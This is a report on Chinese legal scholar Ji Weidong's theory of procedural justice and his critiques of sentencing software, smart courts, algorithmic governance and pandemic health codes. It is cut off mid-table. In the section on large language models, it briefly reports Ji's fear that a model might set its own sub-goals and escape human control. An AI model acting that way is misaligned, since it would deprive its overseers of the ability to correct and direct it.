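# Ji Weidong on artificial intelligence, algorithmic governance and the rule of law

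## Who Ji Weidong is and what he means by the rule of law

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born 1957) is a Chinese sociologist of law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Chinese lawyers know him best for his work on procedural justice, which concerns how fairly a court or official reaches a decision, meaning whether a neutral judge heard both sides and gave reasons. A decision can be fair in this sense whether its result is good or bad. Since the 2000s Ji has also written about computers in Chinese courts, and more recently about platforms, large language models and superintelligence. He repeatedly argues that whoever exercises power through algorithms must be held accountable through fair procedure and open argument. He developed the theory behind this claim in the early 1990s, mostly by thinking about judges and criminal codes.

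### Career

Ji took his first law degree at Peking University in 1983. A year later he and Zhao Zhenjiang published an article on law and science and technology, one of the first papers on law and society in China after Mao. He then moved to Japan, where he took a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University, with a year at Stanford Law School in between. He was already an associate professor at Kobe University when he published Ji (1993), *社会变迁与法制* ("Social Change and the Legal System"). He was a full professor there from 1996 to 2008, then returned to China and was dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University until 2018.

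According to his Shanghai Jiao Tong University faculty page, *Ji Weidong*, he directs the university's Center for AI Governance and Law and heads its China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies. He chairs the China Computer Federation's Association for Computational Law and co-chairs the board of the United Nations University's Global AI Network. He also advises Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI.

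Ji's book *The Significance of Legal Procedures* (2004) takes its title from his most influential essay. Two later books deal with digital law: *Legal Changes in the AI Era* (2020), which he edited, and *The Order of the Metaverse* (2023), on virtual people and crypto assets. Judging by its title, *Procedure and Argumentation: The Essence of Modern Rule of Law* (2025) returns to procedure. Ji seems to regard digital law as a new field for his theory of procedure, which he has never dropped.

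### Arbitrary judges and the 1993 essay

Chinese legal thinking of the 1990s gave little weight to procedure. Qi and Zhang (2000), in *试论民事程序法的意义* ("On the Significance of Civil Procedure Law"), describe the prevailing attitude as "heavy on substance, light on procedure". On this view, substantive law fixed people's rights and duties, and procedure was only the technique for putting them into effect, so a shortcut did no harm if it still produced the right verdict.

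In his 1993 essay "The Significance of Legal Procedure", Ji criticized the way Chinese lawmakers had dealt with arbitrary judges, in a passage that Ji (2021) quotes at length in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*. Dynasty after dynasty, they wrote criminal codes that fixed penalties so tightly that judges had almost nothing left to decide. Ji remarked that it was a pity the computer had not yet been invented, or China's ancestors might have designed software for automatic sentencing. He found the lawmakers' motive understandable but the effect terrible, because they had removed choice along with arbitrariness, and he thought the value of legal procedure lay in the room it left for choice.

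Suppose two people steal the same sum, one of them from an employer who has not paid her for months. Under a fixed scale of sentences, both get the same punishment. A judge with some discretion can treat them differently, either because their circumstances differ or because somebody paid a bribe. A code that removes this discretion stops bribes from affecting the sentence, but also stops the judge from considering the circumstances. Procedural rules leave the judge her discretion but require her to hear both sides and explain her reasons before she uses it.

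Ji himself qualified the passage's historical claim eleven years later. In *Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China*, Ji (2004) writes that magistrates traditionally applied the law mechanically in serious cases but had a great deal of discretion in trivial ones. His best example is a case from the Song dynasty (960–1279) about a family that broke off their daughter's engagement. The magistrate, Liu Kezhuang, began by reciting the law: sixty strokes for breaking such a promise, a hundred for engaging a daughter twice, and a year in prison for marrying her off twice. He found that the engagement card amounted to a binding promise, but he declined to rule and told the families to settle the matter in private. Over six further hearings he asked whether any relatives or neighbours could mediate, warned both sides of prison, and sent them away to think again, until they agreed and he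 could close the case on their terms. Ji compares him to the Sphinx, who keeps asking the riddle and punishes a wrong answer.

So the Chinese magistrate did not apply the law mechanically, but neither half of the tradition allowed much open contest over what the law required. In grave cases the code had already settled the matter, and in minor ones the magistrate wore the parties down until they consented. Ji finds in the old sources a fear of "open-ended argumentation" (*wu qiong zhi ci*), the endless quibbling that rulers expected if they let people argue about what the law meant.

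### Interpretation and argumentation

Ji's alternative depends on a distinction between legal interpretation and legal argumentation (法律议论), which he draws in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argumentation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence") (2019).

In nineteenth-century doctrine, legal interpretation is a syllogism. The statute is the major premise and the facts are the minor premise. The judge matches the facts to each element of the rule and derives the result. If the rule yields exactly one answer, the ruling takes its legitimacy from the statute.

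Deduction from a statute can lead to two opposite results. Suppose the law requires the parties to a contract to act in good faith, and a seller kept quiet about a defect the buyer could have spotted. Two competent judges can disagree about the case without either making a logical mistake, and neither can say that the statute alone made his answer right. The American legal realists pressed this point, and from the 1970s the critical legal studies movement pressed it harder, until judging began to look like a matter of preference or ideology. Ji wants to stop well short of that view. He accepts that deduction often fails to settle the case, and looks to the exchange of reasons among the parties, their lawyers and the judge for the legitimacy that deduction can't provide.

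That exchange has rules, four of which Ji takes from the Japanese legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo. Only contested claims need an argument. The speaker has to give that argument only to those who disagree, and they must in turn say why they disagree. Both sides may appeal to ideas they already share, so an overlap in their views can justify a result. These rules partly answer the old fear that argument will never end, because undisputed claims need no defence and an objector who can give no reason drops out.

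Ji's test of success is harder to defend. He counts a conclusion as justified when a "universal audience", a notion from the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman, accepts it and no one raises further objections. But losing defendants usually still object. Ji himself had recognized in 2004 that when a court insists on unanimity, the most obstinate party largely decides the outcome, or the court pressures people to conform. The universal audience therefore has to be an imagined group of people willing to weigh reasons. A judge can address that audience and still rule against someone who will never be convinced.

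The 2019 article also makes procedural justice more exact. Ji starts from Lon Fuller, the American legal philosopher who held that good law must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and that the government must keep its own rules. Ji reads all eight standards as ways of excluding arbitrariness, whether the lawmaker's, the official's or the judge's. He then names five tests for whether a procedure has excluded it:

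- reasonableness, which he measures by agreement;
- neutrality, meaning that the judge hears both sides equally and nobody judges his own case;
- objectivity, meaning among other things that someone else could reproduce the result;
- consistency;
- fairness, which is mainly equality, but also covers splitting the difference in doubtful cases and drawing lots in intractable ones.

Ji considers drawing lots fair because nobody can manipulate it, even though it has no tendency to produce the right answer. He assigns the soundness of the result to substantive justice, which in his account includes the balance of interests and the fit between a decision and its purpose.

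### Why judges have authority

Ji's account of the rule of law grows out of this. He wrote in 2021 that its essence is "to convince people, not to force people". People in any society have conflicting interests and values, and a court that wants its rulings to settle those conflicts must let every view compete on equal terms. The result must be free of contradiction and rest on the values that society shares most widely. Courts still need force, and *两种价值序列下的程序基本矛盾* (2002), a Chinese article on the tensions built into procedure, presents consent and compulsion as checks on each other. The need for the parties' consent limits the decision-maker's whims, and compulsion keeps consent within bounds. Liu Kezhuang's courtroom had both, but he used the threat of force to extract consent, and the hearings did little to test anyone's reasons.

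The theory becomes easier to examine as a chain of premises. The numbering is not Ji's, but the steps follow his 2021 article closely.

1. A court's final ruling binds people who still disagree with it, and the law gives judges independence and immunity so that they can make such rulings.
2. Judges are entitled to that position only on certain conditions. The state selects them strictly for knowledge and character, they are neutral, they hear cases in the open, the parties contest each other's proofs and arguments, the ruling rests on legal reasons, and a higher court can review it.
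3. A change that keeps these conditions on paper, but stops them from influencing the decision, takes away the ground of the entitlement.
4. Such a change therefore weakens the authority of courts, even if their rulings are as accurate as before.

In everything he later writes about AI, Ji relies mainly on the last step, the argument about authority. He often pairs it with a doubt that software can judge difficult cases well. Unlike the argument about authority, that doubt loses force each time the software improves.

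The strength of Ji's argument depends largely on what "authority" means. If it means that people will stop accepting the rulings of courts that bypass argument, it is a prediction, and Ji's own evidence points partly the other way. He reports that corruption and abuse of discretion by human judges had badly shaken public confidence, which helped make sentencing software attractive. People who have watched a procedure fail may well prefer a machine. If authority means that a court has a right to the loser's obedience, the argument is stronger. Someone who must give up her house or her liberty can reasonably demand a chance to answer the case against her, and high average accuracy across other people's cases does not give her that chance. Ji moves between the two senses without marking the difference, but his argument needs the second.

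### Bad judges and other objections

An obvious objection is that defending judges' discretion also seems to protect those who are corrupt or badly trained. Ji acknowledges miscarriages of justice and "yin and yang" judgments, in which a court produces two contradictory rulings in the same case. He answers with the second premise. A judge's privileges are conditional, and a judge who decides behind closed doors or ignores a party's evidence has broken the conditions. Open hearings and appeals also let others discover such breaches.

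That is a good reply for a court that meets the conditions, but it does little to help a litigant whose court does not. She might accept every premise and still prefer a mechanical rule until better judges arrive. Ji expects, however, that if machines fix the format of courtroom dialogue while legal reasoning in China is still weak, they will hold back judges' skill and professional ethics, so the better judges may never arrive. Qin (2003), in *法學家的現實挑戰* ("The Practical Challenge for Jurists"), borrows a similar circular argument from the legal scholar He Weifang. People say that poor judges need control rather than independence, but judges under control lose their self-respect and then judge worse. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with evidence on how fast judges improve when the state trusts them.

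Chinese scholars have raised other objections to Ji's approach, known as neoproceduralism. Routledge, which publishes an English volume of his work, describes the approach as the earliest of its kind in China, but critics have questioned how new it is. They have also accused Ji of valuing procedure only for its usefulness. The premises above partly support this charge, since they defend procedure as the source of a court's authority. However, the reference to a lost house or liberty suggests a defence that does not depend on usefulness.

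Zhu Suli has made the charge of looking to the West most directly. In *Sending Law to the Countryside*, his book on China's lowest courts, he accuses the country's legal scholars of chasing Western theory while knowing little of law outside Beijing and Shanghai. Ji does draw on Fuller and Perelman, but he also argued in 1993 that reformers should look among China's existing conditions for places where new institutions could take root. Ji could agree with the related complaint that his stress on procedure clashes with Chinese legal tradition, because he diagnoses the same clash himself.

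Ji thinks that procedure can restrain power through what he calls the cocoon effect, after the silkworm that binds itself in its own thread. In Qin's account, the parties set aside their rank, and since nobody can know the result in advance, even a weak party has reason to take part. Once they have argued the case and the court has ruled, the ruling binds them all, including the state. Qin admires the design and finds it more reassuring than policies that change overnight, but adds that the state must answer for its legal commitments only as long as it is still willing to use the procedure. Qin also fears that an alliance of political, economic and intellectual elites could capture the courts.

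Ji does at least explain why a government might choose to bind itself. In his 1993 article on social change, he described a China that repeatedly delegated power and took it back, without ever building institutions to match a modern society. He proposed to end this cycle with a "legal channel" between the choices of individuals and those of institutions. Escaping the cycle gives a government a motive to bind itself, but Ji's proposal gives nobody else the means to keep it bound.

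## AI in the courts: assistance, replacement and the calculation of values

### The sentencing program at Zichuan

Ji's main example of a court that relied too much on a machine is the Zichuan District Court in Zibo, Shandong province. From 2003 the court worked with a Beijing software company on a program for criminal sentencing. According to Reuters' *Justice at the click of a mouse in China* (2006), the court had used the program in more than 1,500 cases, and the program covered about a hundred crimes, including robbery, murder and state security offences. Judges typed in the details of the crime and any mitigating circumstances, and the program immediately proposed an outcome. AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006) describes this proposal as advice to the judge.

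The court's president, Wang Jiandong, argued that judges in a rural, mountainous district were often poorly trained and abused their discretion, and that the software would hold them to a common standard. Ji gives the court some credit for this. He was not surprised that the program caught on, because it suited an old habit he had criticized in 1993, that of fixing penalties in advance. Papagianneas's dissertation *Smart courts, smart justice* (2024) gives a more recent cause, a Marxist-Leninist conviction that automation will turn the administration of justice into a real science. The two explanations are compatible, and both are plausible.

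In the 2010s the Supreme People's Court built a much larger programme, the smart court (智慧法院), which runs courts with networks, databases and AI tools. One Shanghai court's 2012 system had 35 subsystems, for tasks such as submitting cases, holding remote hearings and analysing judgments. Ji warns against equating the smart court with robot judges. He strongly supports software that saves judges from searching and copying, but objects when judges have to base their rulings on its output or when it writes the rulings itself.

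### Why Ji wants AI to stay auxiliary

A program like Zichuan's matches facts to rules, but valid rules can conflict. Suppose an older statute gives special protection to people who rent farmland, and a newer general statute on leases does not. Under one legal maxim, the later law displaces the earlier one, and under another, the special law displaces the general one. The two maxims lead to opposite results here, so the judge needs a further reason to prefer one of them. Ji thought that software could not properly represent the higher-order rules that settle such conflicts.

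He also thought that standardized sentences leave out the local context of a crime and the judge's tacit knowledge, meaning what she knows from experience but could not write down as a rule. Chinese legislation makes this worse, because it often leaves words like "reasonable" undefined and because local rules contradict each other. (The English version of his article calls these conditions "suitable" for computer processing, but the argument only makes sense if he meant the opposite.) The article *Sentencing and computation of punishment* objects that a sentence should express society's final evaluation of the offender and the crime, which a computed number does not do. It blames uneven sentencing partly on courts that decide the sentence within the trial of guilt. If that is right, defendants need a proper chance to argue about the sentence, which software does not give them.

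Ji also worries about poor court data, including errors and even figures that courts faked to look productive. Zuo Weimin (2019), in *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), identifies missing data as a deeper problem. Published judgments leave out the judges' discussions, which may contain the real grounds for the decision, and courts publish too few of their rulings on official corruption and on suits against the government. Cleaning the existing data would not fill these gaps.

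Ji's remaining arguments would hold even if the software were good. Caseloads were growing at double-digit annual rates, and judges had to meet statutory deadlines. A computer-drafted judgment may officially be only a reference, but Ji expects overworked judges to rely on it sooner or later. Once that becomes routine, he sees no way to avoid what he calls algorithmic dictatorship (算法独裁), in which software in effect decides cases and nobody can contest or answer for the result. The parties would still argue in court, but their arguments would no longer affect the ruling.

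It would also be unclear who was responsible for the ruling. Suppose a defendant gets too long a sentence because the program ignores a mitigating circumstance. The judge can blame the program, and the company that wrote it never heard the case. Ji therefore wanted legislation to define the role of the engineers and contractors who now help to shape rulings. He concedes that software that logs every step might make mistakes easier to trace.

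Defenders of computer sentencing could point to the US federal sentencing guidelines, which also turn the facts of a crime into a range of punishments. Ji replies that the guidelines are closer to a manual for using discretion. This somewhat understates their force, since they were binding on federal judges until 2005. He argues more convincingly that the guidelines openly state policy choices and that courts can review whether they are constitutional.

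### How objectivity turns into its opposite

In his 2019 article on legal argumentation, Ji develops these worries into a paradox. Courts adopt software to keep the judge's subjective preferences out of the ruling. The software determines in advance which questions matter, so the parties have less to argue about and the judge has less to decide. But someone must choose those questions and the weight of each answer. If nobody in the courtroom can see or dispute these choices, the ruling depends on the preferences of people who never heard the case. Ji describes this as a jump from absolute objectivism to absolute subjectivism.

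Ma Changshan (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The Reshaping Effects of Judicial AI and Their Limits"), shows how many such choices go into a real system. The designers of Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases sorted homicides into four types: those with an eyewitness, those with traces at the scene, those with a corroborated confession, and those in which the suspect denies guilt. They based its evidence standards for homicide mainly on 591 cases that Shanghai courts closed between 2012 and 2016. These choices may all be sensible, but other years or categories could have produced different standards.

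Still, "absolute subjectivism" is too strong. A hidden rule that applies to everyone is different from a judge's whim, because like cases get like results and a defendant can't change the outcome with a bribe. Not all court software is a black box, either. The Zichuan court had compiled written sentencing rules for common crimes, and a court can publish such rules for lawyers to check. The charge is a much better fit for systems that learn from past cases.

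To the objection that a judge's mind is also a black box, Ma answers that human errors are scattered and open to correction, whereas an error in an algorithm is repeated everywhere. He also argues persuasively that if all four levels of Chinese courts use the same algorithm, a higher court will only reproduce the result it is supposed to review. If each level has its own algorithm, someone must make sure that all four are equally good.

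### Ji's plan for computing legal argument

Despite these warnings, Ji spends most of the 2019 article on how computers could support legal argumentation, the open exchange of reasons that he wants to protect.

His plan starts from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme for breaking an argument into parts. Suppose a landlord has accepted late rent for six years and then evicts the tenant for paying late. In Ji's version of the scheme, the tenant makes a claim (she may stay), states the relevant facts (six years of late payments) and gives a ground (people may not contradict conduct on which others have relied). She supports that ground, perhaps with earlier rulings, and the landlord offers a rebuttal, perhaps a clause in the lease. Each step also has a measure of reliability. A computer could record the dispute as a series of such moves. Each side could also concede a point or withdraw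 a claim, and rules would divide speaking time and the burden of proof fairly.

The grounds come from a catalogue of legal topics, the stock principles from which lawyers argue. Ji reprints the German jurist Gerhard Struck's list of 64, which ranges from "hear the other side" to the principle that the law does not demand the unbearable. Ji admits that the list is untidy. More detailed rules guide the use of each topic. For the ban on self-contradiction, one rule is to compare the tenant's loss if the landlord may change course with the landlord's loss if he may not. Under another, the tenant's case is stronger the longer the earlier conduct lasted.

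When topics conflict, the computer needs weights. Ji borrows a method from the study of social networks, in which a person is more central the more people they know and the better connected those people are. His example has six topics, A to F, with links A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. A link means that two topics bear on each other in argument. The simplest weight is a topic's number of links, which puts C first with four.

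The American sociologist Phillip Bonacich's method then replaces each topic's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores. C's neighbours are A, B, D and E, so its new score is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. D's neighbours are C, E and F, so its new score is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The computer repeats this step until the proportions between the scores settle, then divides every score by the largest.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
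|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After one reweighting | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Final values in Ji's article | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Final values, recalculated | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Ji's article ranks C third, behind D and E, apparently by mistake. Its value for C, 0.89, is 8/9, which is C's score after a single reweighting, while the other values in that row are fully settled. The recalculation in the last row, which is not Ji's, ends in a three-way tie between C, D and E. To confirm the tie, suppose that C, D and E each have the value 1 and that every score grows by a factor of λ in each round once the proportions have settled. A and B each have C as their only neighbour, so each has the value 1/λ. F's neighbours are D and E, so F has the value 2/λ. The neighbours of C, of D and of E then each add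 up to 2 + 2/λ, so all three scores grow at the same rate, λ = 2 + 2/λ, which gives λ = 1 + √3, or about 2.73.

Before the scores settle, C's rank depends on when the computer stops. C leads D by 4 to 3 at the start, trails by 8 to 9 after one round, leads by 26 to 23 after two and trails by 62 to 67 after three. The final tie would also break if someone decided that A and B bear on each other and added that one link. C would then rank first alone, with D and E at about 0.88.

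### Are well-connected principles weightier?

The idea has some merit, because abandoning a principle that connects to much of the rest of the law would disturb a great deal. Ji also points to a study that ranked 26,681 American rulings by how they cite one another and checked the ranking against common sense and other measures. But judges had made those citations themselves, usually because they relied on the earlier case, whereas in Ji's network somebody has to decide which topics are linked. A link also does not show whether two principles support each other or conflict. The maxims about later and special laws would certainly be linked, but the judge could not tell from the link which of them should prevail in the farmland case. Some principles with few links may also be close to absolute, such as the rule that nobody may judge his own case.

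The proposal also fits badly with Ji's own warnings. He criticized sentencing software for ignoring context, but a network gives a principle the same weight in every case unless someone adjusts it. He feared that data would preserve the errors of past judgments, yet he suggested weighting principles by how often past judgments cite them, and even by how often they appear in the media and online.

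Ji says legal experts must supervise the system and future models should take the particular situation into account. On those terms, the catalogue and the record of moves would be useful, since they could remind a lawyer of a principle she had overlooked and show which objections nobody had answered. The weights are much harder to defend, because they would settle in advance what the parties came to court to argue about.

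### How much judges actually use the tools

Ji's prediction that judges will defer to software assumes that they use it. In 2019 Zuo found that such software was much discussed but little used. Judges in one city told him that the official tool for finding similar cases returned poor matches, mostly from provinces such as Henan and Shandong and only from certain years. Many of them used commercial search services instead. Some judges in Jiangsu did not use their province's much-praised system at all. Zuo proposed bringing statisticians and computer scientists into law schools to improve the tools. That could make the problem Ji describes worse, because judges are more likely to defer to a tool that works.

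Ma is more impressed by the gains. By 2019, 97.8 per cent of Chinese courts accepted filings online and 58.2 per cent could hold hearings online, though these figures are little evidence of the quality of their rulings. Ma also hopes that a model trained on many rulings will combine the wisdom of the judges who made them. The Shanghai system was trained on 300,000 cases to propose sentences for theft. Averaging cancels errors when they are independent. Ma counts the judges' shared professional background as an advantage, but shared training can also lead them to make the same errors, which averaging preserves. He largely agrees with Ji about hard cases, because deciding them justly requires weighing values that have no fixed order.

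A detail in Ma's account supports Ji's prediction better than anything Ji himself offers. When a Shanghai judge enters a draft judgment, the system shows how far it departs from rulings in similar cases. If she keeps the draft anyway, the system automatically sends it to the head of her division for discussion, so she is free to disagree with the software but has to justify doing so to a superior.

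### The Supreme People's Court's rule of 2022

The Supreme People's Court adopted the auxiliary principle in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which took effect on 8 December 2022. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) gives their release date as 9 December. Article 5 provides, in translation, that "no matter what level technology reaches, AI may not replace judges in adjudicating". Under the same article, AI output may serve only as a reference, the judge is ultimately responsible, and users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

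This is very close to what Ji had recommended, but the document names no scholar and contains no evidence that he influenced it. The idea was also common by then, as Ma had noted in 2020 that most countries treated algorithms as aids to the judge. Like Ji's argument about the authority of courts, the rule would hold even if the software became more accurate than judges.

But article 5 of the court's policy also lets those who supervise and manage judges use AI output as a reference. The court promotes drafting tools, more uniform rulings and automatic warnings about rulings that deviate in articles 8 and 10. So a judge may refuse AI help with a case, but her superiors may still use AI to check her ruling. Article 6 requires systems to be explainable and testable, but it assigns their review to "relevant responsible" bodies and does not mention the parties. Ji considers the parties most important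 because they must be able to contest the result.

### What language models change

Ji published his technical objections before today's large language models existed. In 2019 he wrote that AI lacked common sense, did not understand what words mean and was fit only for narrow, elementary tasks. This no longer describes what software can do. Current models can handle everyday situations and argue either side of a conflict between two statutes. The Supreme People's Court made large language models for legal work a research priority in article 16 of its 2022 opinions, issued about a week after the release of ChatGPT.

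Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, writes that reformers expected judicial AI to streamline case management, help judges draft opinions and suggest sentences. Ji was willing to hand over the first two tasks, at least in part, but suggested sentences raise the Zichuan problem again.

Judges are still under pressure to conform. Fan Chuanming (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Observation"), describes how digital systems let court managers follow a case at every stage, where they used to check mainly before and after. Fan, who teaches at Ji's university, compares a judge to an inmate in a panopticon, a prison where one guard can watch every cell. Ma had used the same image in 2020 to argue the opposite, that digital courts would make everyone equally visible to one another. Fan finds that the visibility is one-way and pushes judges towards rulings that are uniform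 in form. Ji expected judges to defer because they were tired and overworked, but if Fan is right, they also have to worry about their superiors.

Better models do not remove Ji's worry about responsibility, and they cannot learn from reasons that courts never wrote down. They do change the argument about black boxes, because a language model can include reasons in its draft. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached the result, but the losing party can at least challenge them. By Ji's standards this improves on a program that gives a sentence without reasons, as long as the judge has the time and freedom to change the draft when a challenge succeeds.

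## The Algorithmic Leviathan and due process for code

A judge can overrule sentencing software used in court, but Ji's later work deals with code that governs people who may never see a judge. In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2025), he argues that digital technology both takes power from the state and gives it new power, and he considers what could restrain the result.

Ji borrows the Leviathan from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's subjects agree with one another to hand all their strength to a sovereign, but they make no agreement with the sovereign himself, so the contract doesn't limit him. Ji calls this a design for "unlimited government" and finds something similar in Shang Yang, the statesman who strengthened the Chinese state of Qin in the fourth century BC. Modern China has a further reason to neglect such limits. It first encountered Western law through unequal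 treaties, and Ji thinks it has since defended its sovereignty so firmly that limiting the sovereign's power has often come second.

### How the state loses power and regains it

Ji begins with online platforms. A company like Alibaba runs a payment system, rates its users' credit and imposes sanctions on them, much as a government might. Ji compares the American platforms to the East India Company, and their legal immunity for what users post to sovereign immunity. The second comparison is loose, because Congress granted the platforms' immunity and can repeal it.

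His best example is Sesame Credit, a scoring system linked to Alibaba's payment app. A user's score could affect whether she could rent a car or stay in a hotel. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court made an agreement with Sesame Credit to use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts when freezing property and enforcing judgments. Here the state relied on a platform's power. Ji fears that such alliances would leave individuals very little choice. In *加速主義* ("Accelerationism", 2026) he describes technology leaders merging with state power in Washington.

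Blockchains decentralize power, at least at first. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so people can trade without a bank or platform in the middle. Ji thinks it could produce a "sovereign individual" who controls her own data. But he also describes blockchain games in which a few players install bots on many computers and monopolize the game's resources. Bitcoin mining, which large pools dominate, would have been a stronger example of this concentration.

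Large language models pose the newest challenge. By Ji's figures, China had 79 in May 2023 and 238 by the end of October. Because developers no longer design a model's features by hand, he worries that a model might set its own sub-goals and escape human control. His description of the competition as a "war of all models against all models" conflates two threats. A government can regulate companies that build competing models, but a model that nobody controls would threaten those companies too.

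The Chinese state has responded to all three. From 2020 it tightened its legal control over the platforms. For blockchains, the city of Guiyang proposed a "sovereign blockchain" in a 2016 white paper. This keeps the tamper-proof ledger but puts it under state supervision and has several centres instead of none. For large models, the Ministry of Science and Technology started a consortium in April 2023 to link the country's supercomputing centres into one network. That July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and other companies began drafting national standards for testing models. Ji accepts that shared computing and a common base model avoid duplicate investment, but adds that they centralize power.

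Health codes gave the state its most direct new power. During the pandemic, a coloured code on a person's phone determined whether she could take public transport or enter a hospital. Ji writes that red codes and pop-up warnings "electronically shackle" people. He also notes that Shanghai residents organized their own food deliveries and virus tests during the 2022 lockdown, and concludes that sovereignty was reviving and retreating at the same time. *When Grid Meets Web*, a study of grassroots control during the pandemic, suggests a less hopeful reading, in which some of the apparent retreat may have been delegation. The party-state extended its control by handing authority to subdistricts and neighbourhood organizations while rapidly building up its technology.

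Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to control data, networks and AI within its territory. Ji uses the term for both the state's fear of losing control online and the new control it has gained there.

### What counts as an Algorithmic Leviathan

Ji gives no formal definition of the Algorithmic Leviathan, but his examples fit a power that rules people through data and code, using one system to monitor them, make decisions about them and enforce those decisions. In its state form, this power is sovereign and backed by the police, and nobody within its territory can opt out. Its private forms, such as a dominant platform or the owners of an army of bots, depend on market position or technical control. Their users can leave in principle, though they may lose a great deal by doing so. The difference matters for any remedy because a state can fine a platform, but someone else has to restrain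 the state.

Hobbes's sovereign at least issues commands that people can recognize as such. *Erasing Agonism* (2026), an article in political philosophy, argues that algorithmic governance goes further than Hobbes in suppressing contestation. This argument supports Ji's decision to seek a remedy in procedure, which gives people a chance to object.

### Ji's remedy

Ji had already paired algorithmic dictatorship with procedural fairness in the subtitle of a 2023 article on how governments control risk. The remedy in the sovereignty article has four parts:

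1. Developers build fair procedures into AI systems.
2. Separate AI systems share power and check one another.
3. Technical due process governs the code and the people who write it.
4. A prior social consensus supplies the values that the procedures need.

For the third part Ji cites the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, who wrote in 2008 about government computers that cut off people's welfare benefits without notice. In his version, technical due process is a set of questions:

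- How should the law regulate code and its design?
- Who writes the code, and who can control its authors?
- Must anyone justify the code beforehand or correct it afterwards?
- What powers and responsibilities do internet intermediaries have?
- Which rules apply to developing software that uses flows of data?
- What limits apply to digital surveillance and online searches?

Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-Law Risks of Digital Regulation by Government"), wants procedure built into software, so that automated systems tell people their procedural rights and include a fixed point at which officials hear their views. Liu Qichuan (2026), in *自动化行政中程序性权利的保护范式* ("The Limits of Protection for Procedural Rights in Automated Administration"), objects that embedded rights come to depend on the technology, which then erodes them. He is equally doubtful about applying the old procedures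 unchanged, because they do not suit automated systems. Ji says that due process means institutions for free and equal argument and "certainly not computer programmes". By that standard, software might notify someone of a decision and book her a hearing, but it can't replace the hearing.

Ji says very little about how separate systems would check one another. Ma Changshan's objection to courts that share one algorithm applies here too. If government agencies all build their systems on the kind of state-backed base model Ji describes, those systems will tend to fail together.

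The question of who writes the code is more promising. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* ("Legal Control of Algorithms in Automated Administration"), warns that private programmers who translate a statute into code add their own judgments and may rewrite the law. Wang Xixin (2025) describes a similar problem in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* ("Digital Administration and the Changing Allocation of Administrative Powers"). When companies help build the government's digital infrastructure, public decisions shift to them and no one is clearly accountable for the results.

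For the prior consensus, Ji looks to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations initiative that Secretary-General António Guterres announced in 2021. It would base digital governance on human rights and hold platforms accountable. Writing before states had agreed on it, Ji saw it as a possible new social contract. UN member states adopted the compact in September 2024, but it is not legally binding. The analogy with Hobbes is also awkward, because his contract is between individuals and the sovereign is not a party to it, whereas the compact is an agreement between sovereigns that leaves out the people their code governs.

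### Who answers for a wrong red code?

In *China's Covid-19 health code*, Phoebe Zhang reports that William Wei, a Beijing resident out for a run, could not enter a park because of a pop-up on his phone. The health code app wrongly flagged some people as risks, and officials had a motive to flag too many because they could lose their jobs over a missed case.

Suppose a woman's health code turns red because a database confuses her with another passenger. Ji does not work through such a case, but his scheme suggests how it should be handled. Her phone would show which record caused the restriction and connect her with an official who could lift it. A second system might have checked the match before the colour changed. The rules behind the colours would be public, and a named body would be accountable for them.

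On paper, Chinese law has provided much of this since the Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Under article 24, a person may demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects her rights and interests, and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The law's definition of automated decisions covers programs that evaluate someone's health, and article 33 extends the law to state bodies. Under articles 46 and 50, a person can have wrong data corrected and can sue if the body refuses her request. Article 13 lets the state process data without consent in a health emergency, but Liu Junchen, who presented the draft law in 2020, stressed that the other duties would still apply.

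A correction can come too late, because the law requires it to be "prompt" but sets no deadline and does not lift the restriction while she waits. A court ruling months later is little use to someone who missed an operation. The right to an explanation is also hard to apply. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a Shanghai district court, find in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial Development and Review of the Algorithm-Explanation Rule") that article 24 is vague and that courts lack settled rules for reviewing explanations.

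A harder case arose in Henan province in 2022. ChinAI's *Greetings from a world where…* recounts how hundreds of people travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand savings that regional banks had frozen, and found their health codes had turned red. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials. No algorithm had made a mistake, and because article 24 covers automated decisions, it may not apply when officials turn a code red by hand, even though the person holding the phone sees the same screen.

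So someone in Henan was held accountable, but only by superiors and only after a scandal. For *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("Perceptions of Algorithmic Risk in Automated Administrative Discretion"), Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) studied 9,328 posts about the case on the social network Weibo. They found a sudden, mostly negative reaction driven by opinion leaders. A single traveller with a wrong code could not count on such attention. Technical due process would have to cover everyone who can change the code's output, as well as those who write the code.

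### Which duties bind companies and which bind the state

The table compares the Chinese rules for companies with those for state bodies. The first three questions come from Ji's list, and this report adds the last two. Article numbers refer to the Personal Information Protection Law.

| Question | Companies | State bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Must anyone justify the code beforehand? | Impact assessment before making automated decisions (arts. 55–56) | The same |
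| Who controls its authors? | Supervision of data contractors (art. 21), plus algorithm filing for services that can sway opinion | Supervision of data contractors (art. 21), but no general filing duty for administrative decisions |
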